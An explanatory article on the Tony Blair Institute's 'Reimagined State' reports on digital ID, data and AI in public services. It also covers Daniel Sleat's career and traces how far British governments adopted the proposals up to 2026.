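# Daniel Sleat and the Tony Blair Institute's reports on reimagining the state with technology

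## Who is Daniel Sleat, and which reports make up the Tony Blair Institute's programme?

The Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) is a not-for-profit organisation that publishes policy papers and advises governments. Its executive chairman is Tony Blair, the Labour prime minister of the United Kingdom from 1997 to 2007. According to *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*, a short profile on an Asian Development Bank site, the Institute advises political leaders on strategy, policy and delivery, and on the use of technology in all three.

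In February 2023 the Institute began publishing a series of reports on how Britain should respond to new technology. In the first, *A New National Purpose* (2023), Blair and William Hague, a former leader of the Conservative Party, argued that science and technology should become the country's organising aim, and that the state would have to change to make this possible. Later papers develop the second point, focusing on data, digital identity and artificial intelligence (AI). TBI now calls that part of its agenda the "Reimagined State".

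Daniel Sleat is a senior policy adviser at the Institute. He works on geopolitics and is not known to have written any of the main reports on reimagining the state.

### Sleat's career and writing

Sleat studied history and German at King's College London, then international relations as a postgraduate there. He worked on David Miliband's 2010 campaign for the Labour leadership and advised Jack Straw, a former foreign secretary, until 2015. According to a speaker biography, Lockdown University's *Daniel Sleat*, he spent five years at TBI as Blair's special adviser before becoming head of the research unit in the policy division. An earlier contributor page, Institut Montaigne's *Daniel Sleat*, describes the adviser's job as support on briefing, research and policy.

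The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) staff profile *Daniel Sleat* gives his current title as Senior Policy Advisor, Geopolitics (Europe and Global Trends). In that role he works mostly on Russia and its dealings with the rest of the world. According to the profile, he has also led TBI's response to the Covid-19 pandemic, driven its work on Ukraine after the full-scale Russian invasion of 2022, and run a team of researchers on the renewal of progressive politics around the world. He has advised client governments with Blair, in one case on constitutional reform.

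Two of these jobs come close to the subject of the reports. Blair and Hague took the speed of Britain's vaccine programme as their example of what government can do when it has a clear purpose, and several TBI papers on the state are addressed to progressive parties. It would be easy to infer from this that Sleat helped to write them. The published names do not support the inference:

- **February 2023, innovation.** James Phillips, a co-author, named six colleagues when he announced the report in his newsletter (Phillips, in *S&T*): Benedict Macon-Cooney, Jess Northend, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Luke Stanley, Tom Westgarth and Jeegar Kakkad. He did not present the list as complete.
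- **June 2023, AI.** The title page of the second *A New National Purpose* report, by Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues (2023), gives four authors and seven contributors. Stanley and Westgarth are the other two authors.
- **May 2024, government.** *Governing in the Age of AI* is the work of Iosad, Railton and Westgarth (2024).
- **January 2025, voters.** The Tony Blair Institute's *Disruptive Delivery* (2025) credits two contributors, Tim Rhydderch and Jessica Lythgow. Its theme, how mainstream parties can win back voters, is the nearest of the five to Sleat's work on progressive politics.
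- **January 2026, public services.** Oliver Large and Ryan Wain are the contributors to the Tony Blair Institute's *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI* (2026).

The Tony Blair Institute counts 77 "insights" under Sleat's name, so he may well have written something shorter on government and technology. As a former head of research, he may also have advised colleagues without being credited. But there is no basis for attributing the programme's arguments to him.

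Sleat has published little on British domestic politics. His author page at the newspaper City AM lists twelve articles, and eight of the ten most recent are about Russia, Ukraine or Nato. One of the other two is about men's mental health. The other, published on 18 October 2022, is about Labour, which according to the headline needed a clear path to do "more – with less" to repeat its 1997 victory. Sleat opened with a poll that put Labour 26 points ahead of the Conservatives, and noted that even a less favourable poll would give the party a landslide on the scale of 1997. Four months later Blair and Hague also promised better services at lower cost. The resemblance is weak, because doing more with less is a common ambition for an opposition that expects to inherit strained public finances, and TBI had already begun to publish on the subject.

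### The New National Purpose series

The reports grew out of Future of Britain, a Tony Blair Institute policy initiative with its own conference. Three weeks before Sleat's article, the Institute told policymakers in *Technology and the Future of Britain* (2022) that all policy was now "tech policy". At the time, it described the initiative's aim as reinvigorating progressive politics.

The February 2023 report was meant for a wider audience. As former leaders of opposing parties, Blair and Hague were well placed to seek a consensus that would survive a change of government. Much of the report is about industrial and science policy, including AI, biotechnology and climate technology, and it recommends changes to pension funds, planning, university spinouts and research funding. Its case for urgency rests on comparisons with other countries. For example, Britain then had 1.3 per cent of the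 computing power of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy.

The June 2023 report took up AI alone. Macon-Cooney and colleagues gave five reasons why ordinary policymaking would struggle with it:

1. The technology was developing faster than some of its own pioneers had expected.
2. Progress came from experiment rather than from a guiding theory, so that developers did not know the full extent of what their systems could do.
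3. The necessary expertise sat with a small number of people, mostly in private laboratories and not in government.
4. Machines that outperform humans would have capabilities nobody could yet imagine.
5. The automation of mental work could change how society is arranged, and quickly.

They asked the government to increase public computing capacity by ten times as much as it then planned, and to set up a national laboratory to research and test safe AI. The first two of their reasons have held up well. The report is also dated, because it treats GPT-4 as the frontier and suggests that large language models might not lead to general intelligence.

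The biotechnology report followed on 25 January 2024. The Tony Blair Institute's press release, *Blair and Hague issue joint biotech plan for health-care revolution* (2024), lists an NHS data trust, a biotechnology laboratory, a biosecurity taskforce, and changes to the rules on venture capital and stock-market listings. A report on health data came out under the New National Purpose name in May 2024, but the *Publications* page of William Hague's website does not include it among the seven joint reports, which cover innovation, AI, biotechnology, robotics (October 2024), science (February 2025), biosecurity and quantum technology. The science report, the Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* (2025), is dated 19 February 2025 and covers using AI to speed up scientific discovery.

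After the first two reports, the joint series covered individual technologies and scientific fields. The argument about how government should work continued mainly in other TBI papers.

### From the "strategic state" to the "Reimagined State"

In the February 2023 report, Blair and Hague used "strategic state" to mean a government that adopts new technology throughout its own operations. They expected such a state to be "smaller in scope but more effective in its delivery", but also wrote that the question was not one of size. These statements are compatible only if a smaller state is a by-product of better technology rather than a goal. That seems to be what they meant, though they did not say which functions the state would give up.

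TBI held its second Future of Britain conference on 18 July 2023, and the announcement, Tony Blair Institute's *Britain needs a strong policy agenda for its future*, promised plans for a "radical overhaul of the state". Ten days later, the Tony Blair Institute's *A New Direction* (2023) gave a fuller account of what was supposed to be new. In the 1990s, it argued, a government that wanted services to respond to citizens had two tools, setting targets from the top and introducing competition so that people had a choice of provider. Both were proxies because neither gave the provider direct information about what a particular person needed. According to the paper, digital identity and AI would let citizen and state exchange that information in real time, so the proxies would matter less.

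This is the programme's central idea, and it departs from Blair's own approach in office, when targets and choice were the main instruments of reform. One objection is that targets and competition also put pressure on poor providers to improve, and better information alone does not.

TBI adopted the new name in stages during 2024. In May, Iosad and colleagues described their proposals as a new model to "transform the state". In July, the month Labour returned to office, TBI published *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* through Future of Britain. The trade publication Biometric Update, in *Digital ID and AI are drivers of UK's economic future*, reported that the paper opened by warning that "this is not 1997" and called the economic environment "woeful". Macon-Cooney, TBI's chief policy strategist, made the same case under his own name in *Re-imagining the state*, writing that Britain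 needed to rethink completely how the state delivers for its citizens. By January 2025 TBI was using the phrase as a name, and *Disruptive Delivery* presented "the Reimagined State" as a political narrative that could unite voters.

The papers on governing in the age of AI contain the agenda's practical proposals. The May 2024 report set out the general model, and TBI followed it with recommendations for the NHS, the Department for Work and Pensions, local government and the Spending Review, the process in which the Treasury sets departmental budgets. TBI's web page *The Reimagined State* brings the two labels together. In January 2026, *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI* consolidated the earlier recommendations and gave the agenda its clearest definition, as a long-term redesign of how government operates for the digital and AI era. TBI was still using the "reimagined state" label in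 mid-2026, when its topic page *Reimagined State* included essays by Blair and a piece on why AI in government depends on well-governed data.

The substance is largely the same, but the emphasis has changed. In 2023 the Institute expected the state's scope to shrink. Its 2026 paper instead emphasises capacity, meaning services that can do more without a proportional increase in staff. That paper attributes the belief that the state should "do less but do it better" to Margaret Thatcher's government, although Blair and Hague had described the strategic state in similar terms three years before. The intended audience has also narrowed. The joint reports appealed to all parties, but the 2026 paper offers a theory of "progressive reform" and has a foreword by Lord Reid and Lord Blunkett, who both served in Blair's cabinets. The Institute's press release called them "New Labour stalwarts" (Tony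 Blair Institute, 2026).

### The *Disruptive Delivery* survey

TBI's evidence that voters might want such a state comes from a survey it commissioned from the polling company Deltapoll. Between 6 and 16 September 2024 Deltapoll interviewed just over 12,000 people online, about 2,000 in each of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. It weighted the answers by age, gender, region and past vote.

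The report first divides voters by their attitude to the political system. "Outsiders" believe a remote elite runs politics and ignores them, and want a strong government that acts on common sense. "Insiders" also want change, but think modern societies are complex and policy should follow independent evidence. Respondents placed themselves on a scale of 1 to 10 between the opposed statements in each of three pairs. Those who answered 1 to 3 on at least two pairs counted as Outsiders, and those who answered 7 to 10 on at least two counted as Insiders.

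On this measure 26 per cent were Outsiders, 27 per cent were Insiders and 47 per cent were neither, and no country differed from those figures by more than about four points. TBI concludes that discontent exists everywhere, and that insurgent parties exploit it but did not create it. The consistency across countries is striking, but the similar size of the two groups is less so, because the Insider band covers four points of the scale and the Outsider band only three. If the bands were equally wide, Outsiders would probably outnumber Insiders.

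A second analysis groups parties instead of people. TBI calculated the average position of each party's voters on five dimensions: left and right, open and closed values, belief in economic progress, trust in institutions, and belief that hard work pays. It then grouped the parties into five coalitions using k-means, a method that sorts items into a chosen number of clusters so that each item is as close as possible to the centre of its cluster.

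| Coalition | Share of sample | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Established Left | 37% | Labour (UK), Democrats (US) |
| Traditional Centre | 26% | Conservatives (UK), Renaissance (France) |
| Established Right | 14% | Conservatives (Canada), better-off Trump supporters (US) |
| Insurgent Left | 13% | Greens (UK), La France Insoumise (France) |
| Insurgent Right | 10% | Reform UK, National Rally (France) |

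TBI acknowledges that averages hide disagreement within a party. The analyst also has to choose the number of clusters. The five coalitions are therefore a convenient way to arrange the data, and another researcher might reasonably have chosen four or six.

Two findings matter most for the programme. When made to choose, respondents generally preferred competent politicians to those who shared their values, though French Outsiders were an exception. Outsiders and Insiders also both expected today's children to end up worse off than their parents, by 54 to 31 per cent and 44 to 28 per cent respectively. The Tony Blair Institute argues from these findings that mainstream parties can recover if they deliver visible results, and that technology is the way to deliver them.

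The support for that last step is weaker. People in all five coalitions tended to think that modern technology makes life better, but they were more divided on whether it would improve public services or economic growth, and they doubted that mainstream politicians could use it well. On a ten-point scale of optimism about AI, most placed themselves between 3 and 7. TBI sees these voters as persuadable, but a range that covers half the scale could equally include people who are indifferent or haven't thought about the question. TBI accepts that governments would have to persuade voters by showing results in schools, hospitals and policing.

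## How would data, digital identity and AI change public services?

The Tony Blair Institute (TBI) begins its case with productivity. *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI* calculates that the inputs to UK public services, such as staff and equipment, rose by almost 25 per cent between 2019 and 2024, while output rose by 14 per cent. On those figures, each unit of input produced about 9 per cent less in 2024 than in 2019. The paper also puts public-sector productivity only 3 per cent below its pre-pandemic level. Both figures show a decline, but they must rest on different measures, and TBI does not reconcile them.

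TBI's explanation is Baumol's cost disease. Wages in labour-intensive services have to keep up with wages in industries where productivity is growing, or staff will leave. A nurse can still treat only one patient at a time, so each treatment costs more even if staff work as well as before. TBI concludes that an outdated operating model causes underinvestment, exhausted staff and long queues, and that more money or better management will not fix them.

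This claim is stronger than the evidence supports. Cost disease was also present in the 2000s, when, by TBI's own account, New Labour's reforms improved outcomes and public satisfaction. It explains a slow rise in costs better than a sharp fall in productivity after 2019.

The other half of the diagnosis is political. New Labour's system of targets, choice and competition, which built on the market discipline of Margaret Thatcher's governments, largely disappeared after the 2008 financial crisis. TBI argues that nothing coherent has replaced it, so ministers now manage the NHS through targets and league tables but are wary of disrupting schools. It does not want to revive the New Labour model, because it thinks that model could only make the old kind of service run better.

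### Always on, personalised and preventative

TBI wants public services to be "always on", meaning that people can get some form of help at any hour. A pupil could get homework help from an AI tutor at 10pm, and a patient could get initial advice before a GP appointment is available. Teachers and doctors would keep their normal hours but spend more of them on difficult cases.

"Personalised" services adjust their content, timing and intensity to the individual. A jobseeker, for example, would receive training suggestions that match their skills and local vacancies. Each interaction would also produce data about what worked and for whom, which staff could use to improve the service for others.

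"Preventative" services look for early signs of trouble, such as rising absence from school or a household falling into debt. They are probably the hardest of the three to achieve. Software can identify a child at risk, but staff still have to help the child, and some of the children it flags would have been fine anyway. Prevention may therefore increase their workload before reducing it. TBI expects automation elsewhere to free the necessary staff time.

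The paper cites private companies as an encouraging example. In fast food, sales per employee rose by about 15 per cent after 2020, as chains introduced mobile ordering and better forecasts of demand. But customers who order through an app know what they want and do part of the work, whereas people who need a disability benefit or a social worker often don't know what they are entitled to.

TBI proposes building the new services in three layers. Digital ID comes first because it connects a person to their records. The second layer consists of shared platforms on which public bodies and outside suppliers can offer compatible tools. TBI's example is the National Parking Platform, which lets drivers use their preferred app in any participating car park while councils keep control of prices. The last and most ambitious layer would collect de-identified data from these platforms so that managers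 could see, for instance, where hospital referrals were being delayed.

### Data and government-led AI

The February 2023 report had already set out much of this infrastructure. Blair and Hague expected about 90 per cent of NHS trusts to have electronic health records by the end of that year, but the records came from more than 60 suppliers whose systems were incompatible. The NHS was then buying a federated data platform, which leaves records in local databases and connects them through a single interface. Blair and Hague thought a single national system would probably be better, because it would impose common standards and connect more easily to clinical trials. TBI warns against a central database for digital ID because it would be vulnerable to leaks, but has not explained why that risk is acceptable for medical records.

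Blair and Hague also wanted the government to develop "sovereign" general-purpose AI, meaning systems like ChatGPT that the state could control. They thought complete dependence on outside suppliers would threaten national security and competitiveness. The government would first buy systems from a consortium of British firms while setting up a public research laboratory modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind. It would also reserve some capacity on public supercomputers for the state's own language models, and departments would bid to an expert board for time on these computers.

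By May 2024 the plan was much narrower. Iosad and colleagues proposed that the government should train only one model from scratch, CrownIntel, for national security. A second, ChatGB, would be an existing model with extra training on legislation and parliamentary records. Departments would build most other tools on commercial models. The estimated cost of CrownIntel was up to £50 million, plus £5 million a year for further development. Blair and Hague had pointed out a year earlier that leading companies were spending billions. A £50 million model could give the government control over sensitive data, but it could not keep pace with the best commercial systems. The later plan is more realistic, and it would leave the government with much of the dependence that the earlier report had warned about.

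The 2023 report also recommended treating public data as a "competitive asset". Blair and Hague noted that ImageNet, a public collection of images, had driven rapid progress in computer vision. Such data sets cost perhaps hundreds of thousands of pounds to produce and created billions in value. Blair and Hague proposed a "Future of Data Challenge", in which the government would ask which data sets people needed and work with private partners to fund the most useful ones.

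### Assistants, AI co-workers and the National Policy Twin

Iosad and colleagues, in a joint report with the AI company Faculty, described how government might work by 2030. Every citizen would have a digital public assistant, available by app, website, kiosk or voice. It would suggest services, fill in forms using information departments already hold, and explain decisions in plain language. The assistant would be accountable to the citizen rather than the government, so people could ask it questions privately before deciding whether to apply for anything.

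Officials would use a platform called the Multidisciplinary AI Support Team (MAST), which brings together many separate AI tools. Each tool would have to pass through three stages of "earned autonomy":

1. As an **AI shadow**, it reaches its own decision on a case while an official decides independently. The official can compare the two and correct the tool.
2. As an **AI helper**, it proposes a decision with reasons, and an official approves it or sends it for review.
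3. As an **AI co-worker**, it makes most decisions itself, and officials check a random 10 per cent.

The stages are a sensible way to introduce a new system, but the final check, which covers a 10 per cent sample, would miss most errors. If an AI co-worker decided 10,000 claims and got 1 per cent of them wrong, the sample would contain about ten of the hundred errors. That is enough to estimate the error rate, but the people affected by the other ninety would have to notice and challenge the mistakes themselves.

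The report proposes a National Policy Twin for ministers and senior officials. This would combine data from across government with models of how policies work, so that officials could compare hundreds or thousands of options instead of four or five. All departments, including the Treasury, would use the same assumptions. Iosad and colleagues expect this to end "tedious debates over assumptions". Agreement on the basic data would help, but departments often most need to debate assumptions about how people will respond to a tax or benefit change, and a shared model could make a doubtful assumption harder to spot.

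### Following a benefit claim

The table below follows a claim for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of long-term illness or disability. In 2024 a decision took 15 weeks on average. The middle column summarises the report's proposals. Ruth, in the right-hand column, is an invented claimant.

| Step | What the report proposes | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the benefit | The assistant compares existing information with the eligibility rules and suggests services. | Ruth has arthritis. Her assistant suggests that she consider PIP. |
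| Sharing data | Departments answer yes-or-no questions where possible instead of sending whole records. The system logs every access. | A department confirms that Ruth is the right age. She agrees to share a hospital letter. |
| Filling the gaps | The assistant reads scanned documents, asks further questions and estimates the chance of approval. | It asks how far Ruth can walk and whether she can cook a meal. |
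| Sorting the case | MAST separates simple cases from complex ones and finds a suitable official. | Ruth's symptoms vary from day to day, so an experienced caseworker takes the claim. |
| Deciding | AI tools summarise the rules and offer an initial judgement based on similar cases. | The caseworker speaks to Ruth and approves the claim. |
| Explaining and paying | The claimant receives reasons, the name of an accountable official and a route to review. Payment goes to a bank account of her choice. | Ruth questions the start date, and the official corrects it. |

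Ruth's claim still needs a caseworker because PIP depends on how a condition affects daily life, and no government database records that fully. Automatic approval suits benefits with simpler rules. In Portugal, for example, the government uses its own data and energy companies' data to find people who qualify for a cheaper tariff, and enrols them automatically. Automation is therefore likely to help most with claims that are already fairly easy to decide.

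The report also proposes letting claimants opt out of AI decisions, but with "a different standard of waiting times". If that means a longer wait, people who need money quickly will have little choice.

For the existing PIP backlog, Iosad and colleagues proposed a more modest step, which was to sort cases better. They calculated that this could raise the number of cases handled by 30 per cent and clear the backlog of new claims in ten months. Their evidence comes from the National Crime Agency, where AI helped analysts to process intelligence referrals. The report describes the result in one place as a 90 per cent increase in productivity and in another as a 90 per cent cut in processing time. The second would mean ten times as many cases in the same time, far more than the first. Sorting criminal intelligence is also a different job from assessing disability. In January 2026 the Tony Blair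 Institute put the number of people waiting for a PIP decision at 826,609, compared with 317,216 in April 2019.

### Digital ID: the design and the once-only principle

These changes depend on the state being able to tell that records in different departments belong to the same person. TBI proposes digital ID for this purpose, and *Time for Digital ID* (Puddick and Wain, 2025) gives the fullest account of the design. People would use the ID to prove who they are, to prove particular facts about themselves, and to access services. It would build on GOV.UK One Login, the government's existing sign-in system, and every resident over 18 would receive a verified account.

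The system would be federated, so departments would keep their own records and exchange only what a task required. A pub could confirm that a customer was over 18 without seeing a date of birth. Citizens could see what information the government held about them, who had looked at it and why.

The once-only principle would reduce the need for forms. Blair and Hague took it from Estonia, where the law bars government from asking citizens for information that another public body already holds. They wanted a similar law in Britain, partly to force departments to share data. The government could then use an NHS birth record and tax data on earnings to offer child benefit automatically. But one wrong entry could affect several services at once, so citizens would need to be able to see and correct their records.

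### Public support and the main objections

In June 2025 a Yonder poll for TBI found that 62 per cent of people supported digital ID and 19 per cent opposed it, compared with 57 and 19 per cent in March 2024. Yonder asked the question after describing the possible uses of digital ID and what it would mean for data-sharing, so the result is better evidence of how people respond to TBI's proposal once they have heard about it than of what they thought beforehand. The poll also measured support for digital ID in principle, not for a compulsory scheme.

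Privacy is the main objection. According to Liberty's *Digital ID* (2026), the government scheme reflected a wider pattern of expanding surveillance powers and a preference for central control. Puddick and Wain reply that a federated system with access logs would be safer than current practice. They cite the 2022 leak of Afghans' personal details, in which a Ministry of Defence official accidentally emailed an unencrypted spreadsheet. Secure connections between departments would reduce the need for such emails but would not stop an official from exporting data and sending it to the wrong person.

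TBI's plans for immigration enforcement raise a more serious difficulty. Puddick and Wain suggest that a "compliance ledger" could record every check by an employer or landlord for the authorities to monitor in real time. This would help catch employers who break the rules, but it would also create a central record of where people work and live, which is close to what privacy campaigners fear.

On civil liberties, Puddick and Wain point to countries such as Estonia and Portugal, which have digital ID and each score 96 out of 100 in Freedom House's ranking of political rights and civil liberties. These examples show that a free society can have digital ID. They are weaker evidence about what a future government might do with the system, which depends more on legal limits than on the technology.

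Digital ID could also exclude people who cannot or do not want to use a smartphone. TBI proposes cards, printed QR codes and public kiosks for them. These would help people without a suitable phone, but not those who lack the documents to prove their identity.

### What happened to the government's scheme

Britain's Parliament passed a law to introduce identity cards in 2006, under Blair, but the next government repealed it in 2010 and scrapped the identity database, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank.

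In September 2025 Keir Starmer's government announced a new digital ID, which people would keep on their phones and use to prove their right to work. Bangor University (2026) noted that the government presented it mainly as a way to stop illegal migration, with easier access to services as a further benefit. TBI had put more emphasis on easier access to services than on stopping illegal migration.

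Ministers dropped the compulsory ID in January 2026. Full Fact's *Digital ID* (2026) reported that Starmer insisted checks on the right to work would still be digital and mandatory. In July his successor, Andy Burnham, cancelled the national scheme. New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026) reported that Burnham's spokesperson said the time and resources would go to priorities such as the cost of living.

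The projected cost was £1.8 billion over three years, and nearly 3 million people had signed a petition against the scheme, according to SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026). The petition shows that a determined minority can matter more than a larger group with mild support. It does not disprove TBI's poll, since 3 million is only about 6 per cent of the adult population. Puddick and Wain had concluded that the political risk lay in delivery, not public acceptance, but the Institute for Government found failures in both. The government had worked in secret and in a hurry, without a budget or clear ministerial leadership, and had left consultation until the end.

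Some of the underlying work has survived the cancellation. Biometric Update reported afterwards that officials are still developing the GOV.UK Wallet, an app for official credentials that may include a digital driving licence. In September 2026 the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, published a review, *Managing digital identity* (2026). *UK watchdog says digital identity can be built with existing foundations* (Burt, 2026) reported the watchdog's view that digital identity could improve services, reduce fraud and raise efficiency. A few days later, *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* (Burt, 2026) reported that identity checks by certified private companies were close to becoming mandatory, while debate continued over the design of the government wallet.

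As of December 2026, Britain has a government sign-in system, a wallet in development and a private market for identity checks, but no national digital ID. This falls short of TBI's plan for a universal system that government owns and runs. More than eight in ten respondents to TBI's survey also wanted government to be in charge.

### Who should control health data?

Digital ID would help public bodies use identifiable records when they deal with a particular person. Medical researchers usually need anonymised records from very large numbers of people. In its May 2024 report on health data, TBI proposed a National Data Trust to manage researchers' access to such records. The Trust would be a company majority-owned by the health department and the NHS.

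The proposed company would earn money by charging for access to the data. Blair and Hague had suggested in 2023 that life-sciences firms could pay to use national health data, where appropriate, and that the income could support public research. The argument for a separate company is that, unlike hospitals, it would have a clear duty to serve researchers and a financial reason to do it well.

UK Biobank, which provides health data from volunteers to researchers, replied that it would be simpler to centralise records within the NHS. Blair and Hague themselves had recommended something close to this in 2023. A company could negotiate prices and contracts, but it could do little until somebody had brought the records together, and the NHS would have to do most of that work either way.

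People also trust the NHS more than private businesses to protect their data, by 73 per cent to 45 per cent in TBI's own polling. Majority public ownership would give the state control of the Trust but still allow private shareholders, and patients might reasonably ask who was profiting from their records.

### Why AI depends on the data

By January 2026 the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) was arguing that AI could not transform government without well-governed data. Its paper that month describes the state as "data-rich but insight-poor", because departments hold a lot of information in systems that do not work together. An AI tool that relies on incomplete or duplicate records will give poor advice however capable the model is. TBI therefore wants common standards, reliable links between records, and clear rules on consent and access before government expands its use of AI.

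In the May 2024 report, Iosad and colleagues estimated that data infrastructure accounts for 50 to 75 per cent of the cost of a typical AI project. They advised government to connect its old systems first and replace them gradually, which would let departments start sooner. Without a national digital ID, departments will have to make many of those connections through One Login and their existing identifiers.

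## Which institutions would have to change, and what has government adopted?

Connecting departments' records takes technical work, funding, skilled staff and the cooperation of each department. TBI argues that British government is badly organised to provide these. Blair and Hague thought the Covid-19 vaccine programme had succeeded because ministers exempted the Vaccine Taskforce, which bought the vaccines, from normal government processes. Nobody had reformed those processes afterwards.

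The Vaccine Taskforce example has limits, as Macon-Cooney and colleagues recognised in June 2023. The taskforce had one clear goal and dealt mostly with companies and laboratories. A team that brings AI into public services has to work out its goals as it goes along, and needs many departments to cooperate.

The general claim has better support in the history of technology. Hill (2026), in *Why we need a Scaling State*, notes that factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s but gained little from them until the 1920s. Managers had been using one motor to turn a central shaft, and the benefits came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Hill also reports a 2025 survey of 1,265 civil servants, in which 30 per cent used AI at work. Of those, 59 per cent at least sometimes used tools that their department had not provided. Many officials are therefore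 willing to use AI, but their departments have not adapted to it.

### Treasury control, procurement and skills

Blair and Hague blamed the Treasury for "policymaking by accountant". They cited figures suggesting that it had no dedicated science and technology staff, although it controlled research spending in detail. Its rules for approving projects suited roads and hospitals, whose costs and benefits officials can estimate in advance. Blair and Hague wanted to give the main research funders budgets for seven to ten years and let outside experts judge the results.

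In 2024 Iosad and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI in government. They asked the National Audit Office to accept that some projects would fail, and the Treasury to fund projects in groups so that successes could make up for failures. Their argument is reasonable for research, where nobody knows the result beforehand, but less convincing for software that handles benefit claims, because officials can measure its cost and error rate. Specialists in a technology may also be more optimistic about it than an auditor.

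Blair and Hague argued that heavy paperwork in procurement favours established suppliers over small companies. They contrasted Britain with the United States, where early government orders helped create markets for semiconductors in the 1960s and reusable rockets in the 2010s.

Government is short of technical skill partly because of pay and slow recruitment, which can take six months. By 2024 TBI wanted government to pay AI specialists at least 75 per cent of the private-sector rate. Blair and Hague proposed "executive ministers", specialists who would run programmes and answer to Parliament but bypass the usual process for appointment to the House of Lords. Macon-Cooney and colleagues said that the government's official advisers had overlooked large language models until ChatGPT was in the news.

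Other researchers share much of this diagnosis. *The Scaling State*, from Re:State, the think tank Hill writes for, identifies funding, procurement, accountability and ownership as obstacles to turning digital strategies into results.

### A science unit for the prime minister

Blair and Hague's main remedy was a science and technology unit spanning 10 Downing Street and the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates other departments. They modelled it on the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The unit would write a single research strategy for all of government, advise the prime minister directly and prepare meetings of the cabinet committee on science. It would also use the prime minister's authority to settle problems between departments.

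Rishi Sunak's government had created a Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) earlier that month. Blair and Hague welcomed it, but thought it was too far from the centre of government to change how other departments worked. They acknowledged that a similar attempt to set up a central unit had stalled in 2021. In June 2023 Macon-Cooney and colleagues changed the plan to a joint No 10 and DSIT team that would focus on AI at first.

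### The Advanced Procurement Agency

The Advanced Procurement Agency would buy risky new products and test them in public services. Each programme manager would take one area, such as diagnosis or teaching, and have wide freedom to decide what to try. Blair and Hague wanted the agency to control less than 2 per cent of the procurement budget, which they called a small share. The public sector spends more than £300 billion a year on procurement, so the ceiling could be about £6 billion.

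One of their examples was a tool for diagnostic screening. Suppose a small company makes software that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, so that radiologists see the most worrying ones first. It might reach general use as follows:

1. **Finding the product.** The health department publishes a list of problems that it wants new companies to solve. A programme manager at the agency chooses the software from those that respond.
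2. **Buying it.** The agency signs a small contract quickly and accepts that the product may fail.
3. **Testing it.** One NHS trust tries the software. The trial could stall if the software cannot read the trust's records, or if managers take months to approve the use of patient data.
4. **Judging the results.** Experts check whether urgent patients got a diagnosis sooner. A good result in one enthusiastic trust may not hold in another with different scanners and patients.
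5. **Spreading it.** The programme manager works with Whitehall to introduce the software more widely.

The last step is the most likely to fail. The agency would pay for the trial, but other trusts would have to find money for the software, training and support. Blair and Hague gave the agency no power to make trusts buy the software. The health department might also have to hold a new competition for a national contract, which the original company could lose.

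Iosad and colleagues renewed the call for the agency in 2024 and addressed some of these delays. Under their plan, one body would check how a product handles data so that each NHS trust would not have to do so separately. They also proposed guaranteed increases in funding for successful AI trials in local government. A similar guarantee for hospitals would do more to solve the problem than a faster first contract.

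No government has created the agency. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for Keir Starmer's government in January 2025, recommended a similar sequence called "scan, pilot, scale". It also recommended central funding to expand successful pilots, which TBI's original plan had lacked. The government broadly accepted the Action Plan, but in April 2026 IPPR's *Acceleration is not a strategy* was still urging ministers to use procurement to steer companies towards the most valuable public uses of AI.

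### Research funding and the national AI laboratory

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) already existed when TBI began the series. It funds ambitious research with fewer controls than other public bodies, and the government gave it an initial budget of £800 million over several years. Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted at least £2 billion a year. They did not reserve any of that money for AI, because they thought ARIA should choose its own programmes. Governments have kept the agency but not funded it on that scale.

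Macon-Cooney and colleagues proposed a new national laboratory called Sentinel. They argued that the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, had failed to keep Britain at the forefront, and that lack of money was not the only reason, since some research groups elsewhere had made progress on small budgets. Under their plan, the government would end the Turing's AI work, transfer the funding to Sentinel and leave the Turing to concentrate on digital twins, which are computer models of real systems.

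Sentinel would test advanced AI systems, develop ways to control them and look for new kinds of AI that are easier to understand. It would need enough money to work near the frontier, and Macon-Cooney and colleagues noted that DeepMind had spent about £1 billion a year before its merger with Google. They also wanted a technical expert in charge, strong security and the same freedoms as ARIA.

They wanted to link the laboratory closely to regulation because AI lacks a guiding theory. Researchers who find a way to detect a dangerous ability are also working out what a regulator should ask companies to test. Sentinel would advise a new British regulator and aim to become part of an international regulator within five years. Companies might begin by sharing their models voluntarily, and the law would later require them to do so if other countries agreed.

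The AI Safety Institute is the closest government has come to Sentinel. Sunak announced it in October 2023 and wrote in The Irish Times (2023) that its experts would examine, evaluate and test new AI. Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), it tests the most powerful models before release, and in 2026 it was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

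This is a large part of what TBI wanted, and the early access suggests that leading companies take the AI Safety Institute seriously. But Sunak did not give it the power to demand a model from a company, and he did not create the regulator that Sentinel was meant to advise. The Alan Turing Institute also survived. In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked it to concentrate on defence and national security.

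The Tony Blair Institute has since changed its idea of a national laboratory. In 2026 it called for a national open-source AI lab that would let Britain influence AI without owning the most advanced models. This is a more modest aim than its earlier one, to build the "brain" of an international regulator.

### From AI Mission Control to the AI Taskforce

In May 2024, two months before Labour took office, Iosad and colleagues proposed an AI Mission Control in No 10, whose chief executive would report to the prime minister. It would combine the Central Digital and Data Office, which set digital policy for departments, with the Incubator for AI, which built AI tools for government. Its four units would cover strategy and purchasing, experiments with new services, civil-service skills, and data.

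The chief secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending, would take responsibility for digital policy, data and AI. The Treasury would tell departments to include AI proposals in their bids for money. Much of Mission Control's power would probably come from this requirement, because a department can ignore advice from No 10 more easily than a condition on its budget.

In July 2024 Labour instead moved both teams to DSIT, together with the Government Digital Service (GDS), to form a "digital centre of government". This brought the teams together, as TBI had wanted, but DSIT had less authority over other departments than No 10 or the Treasury.

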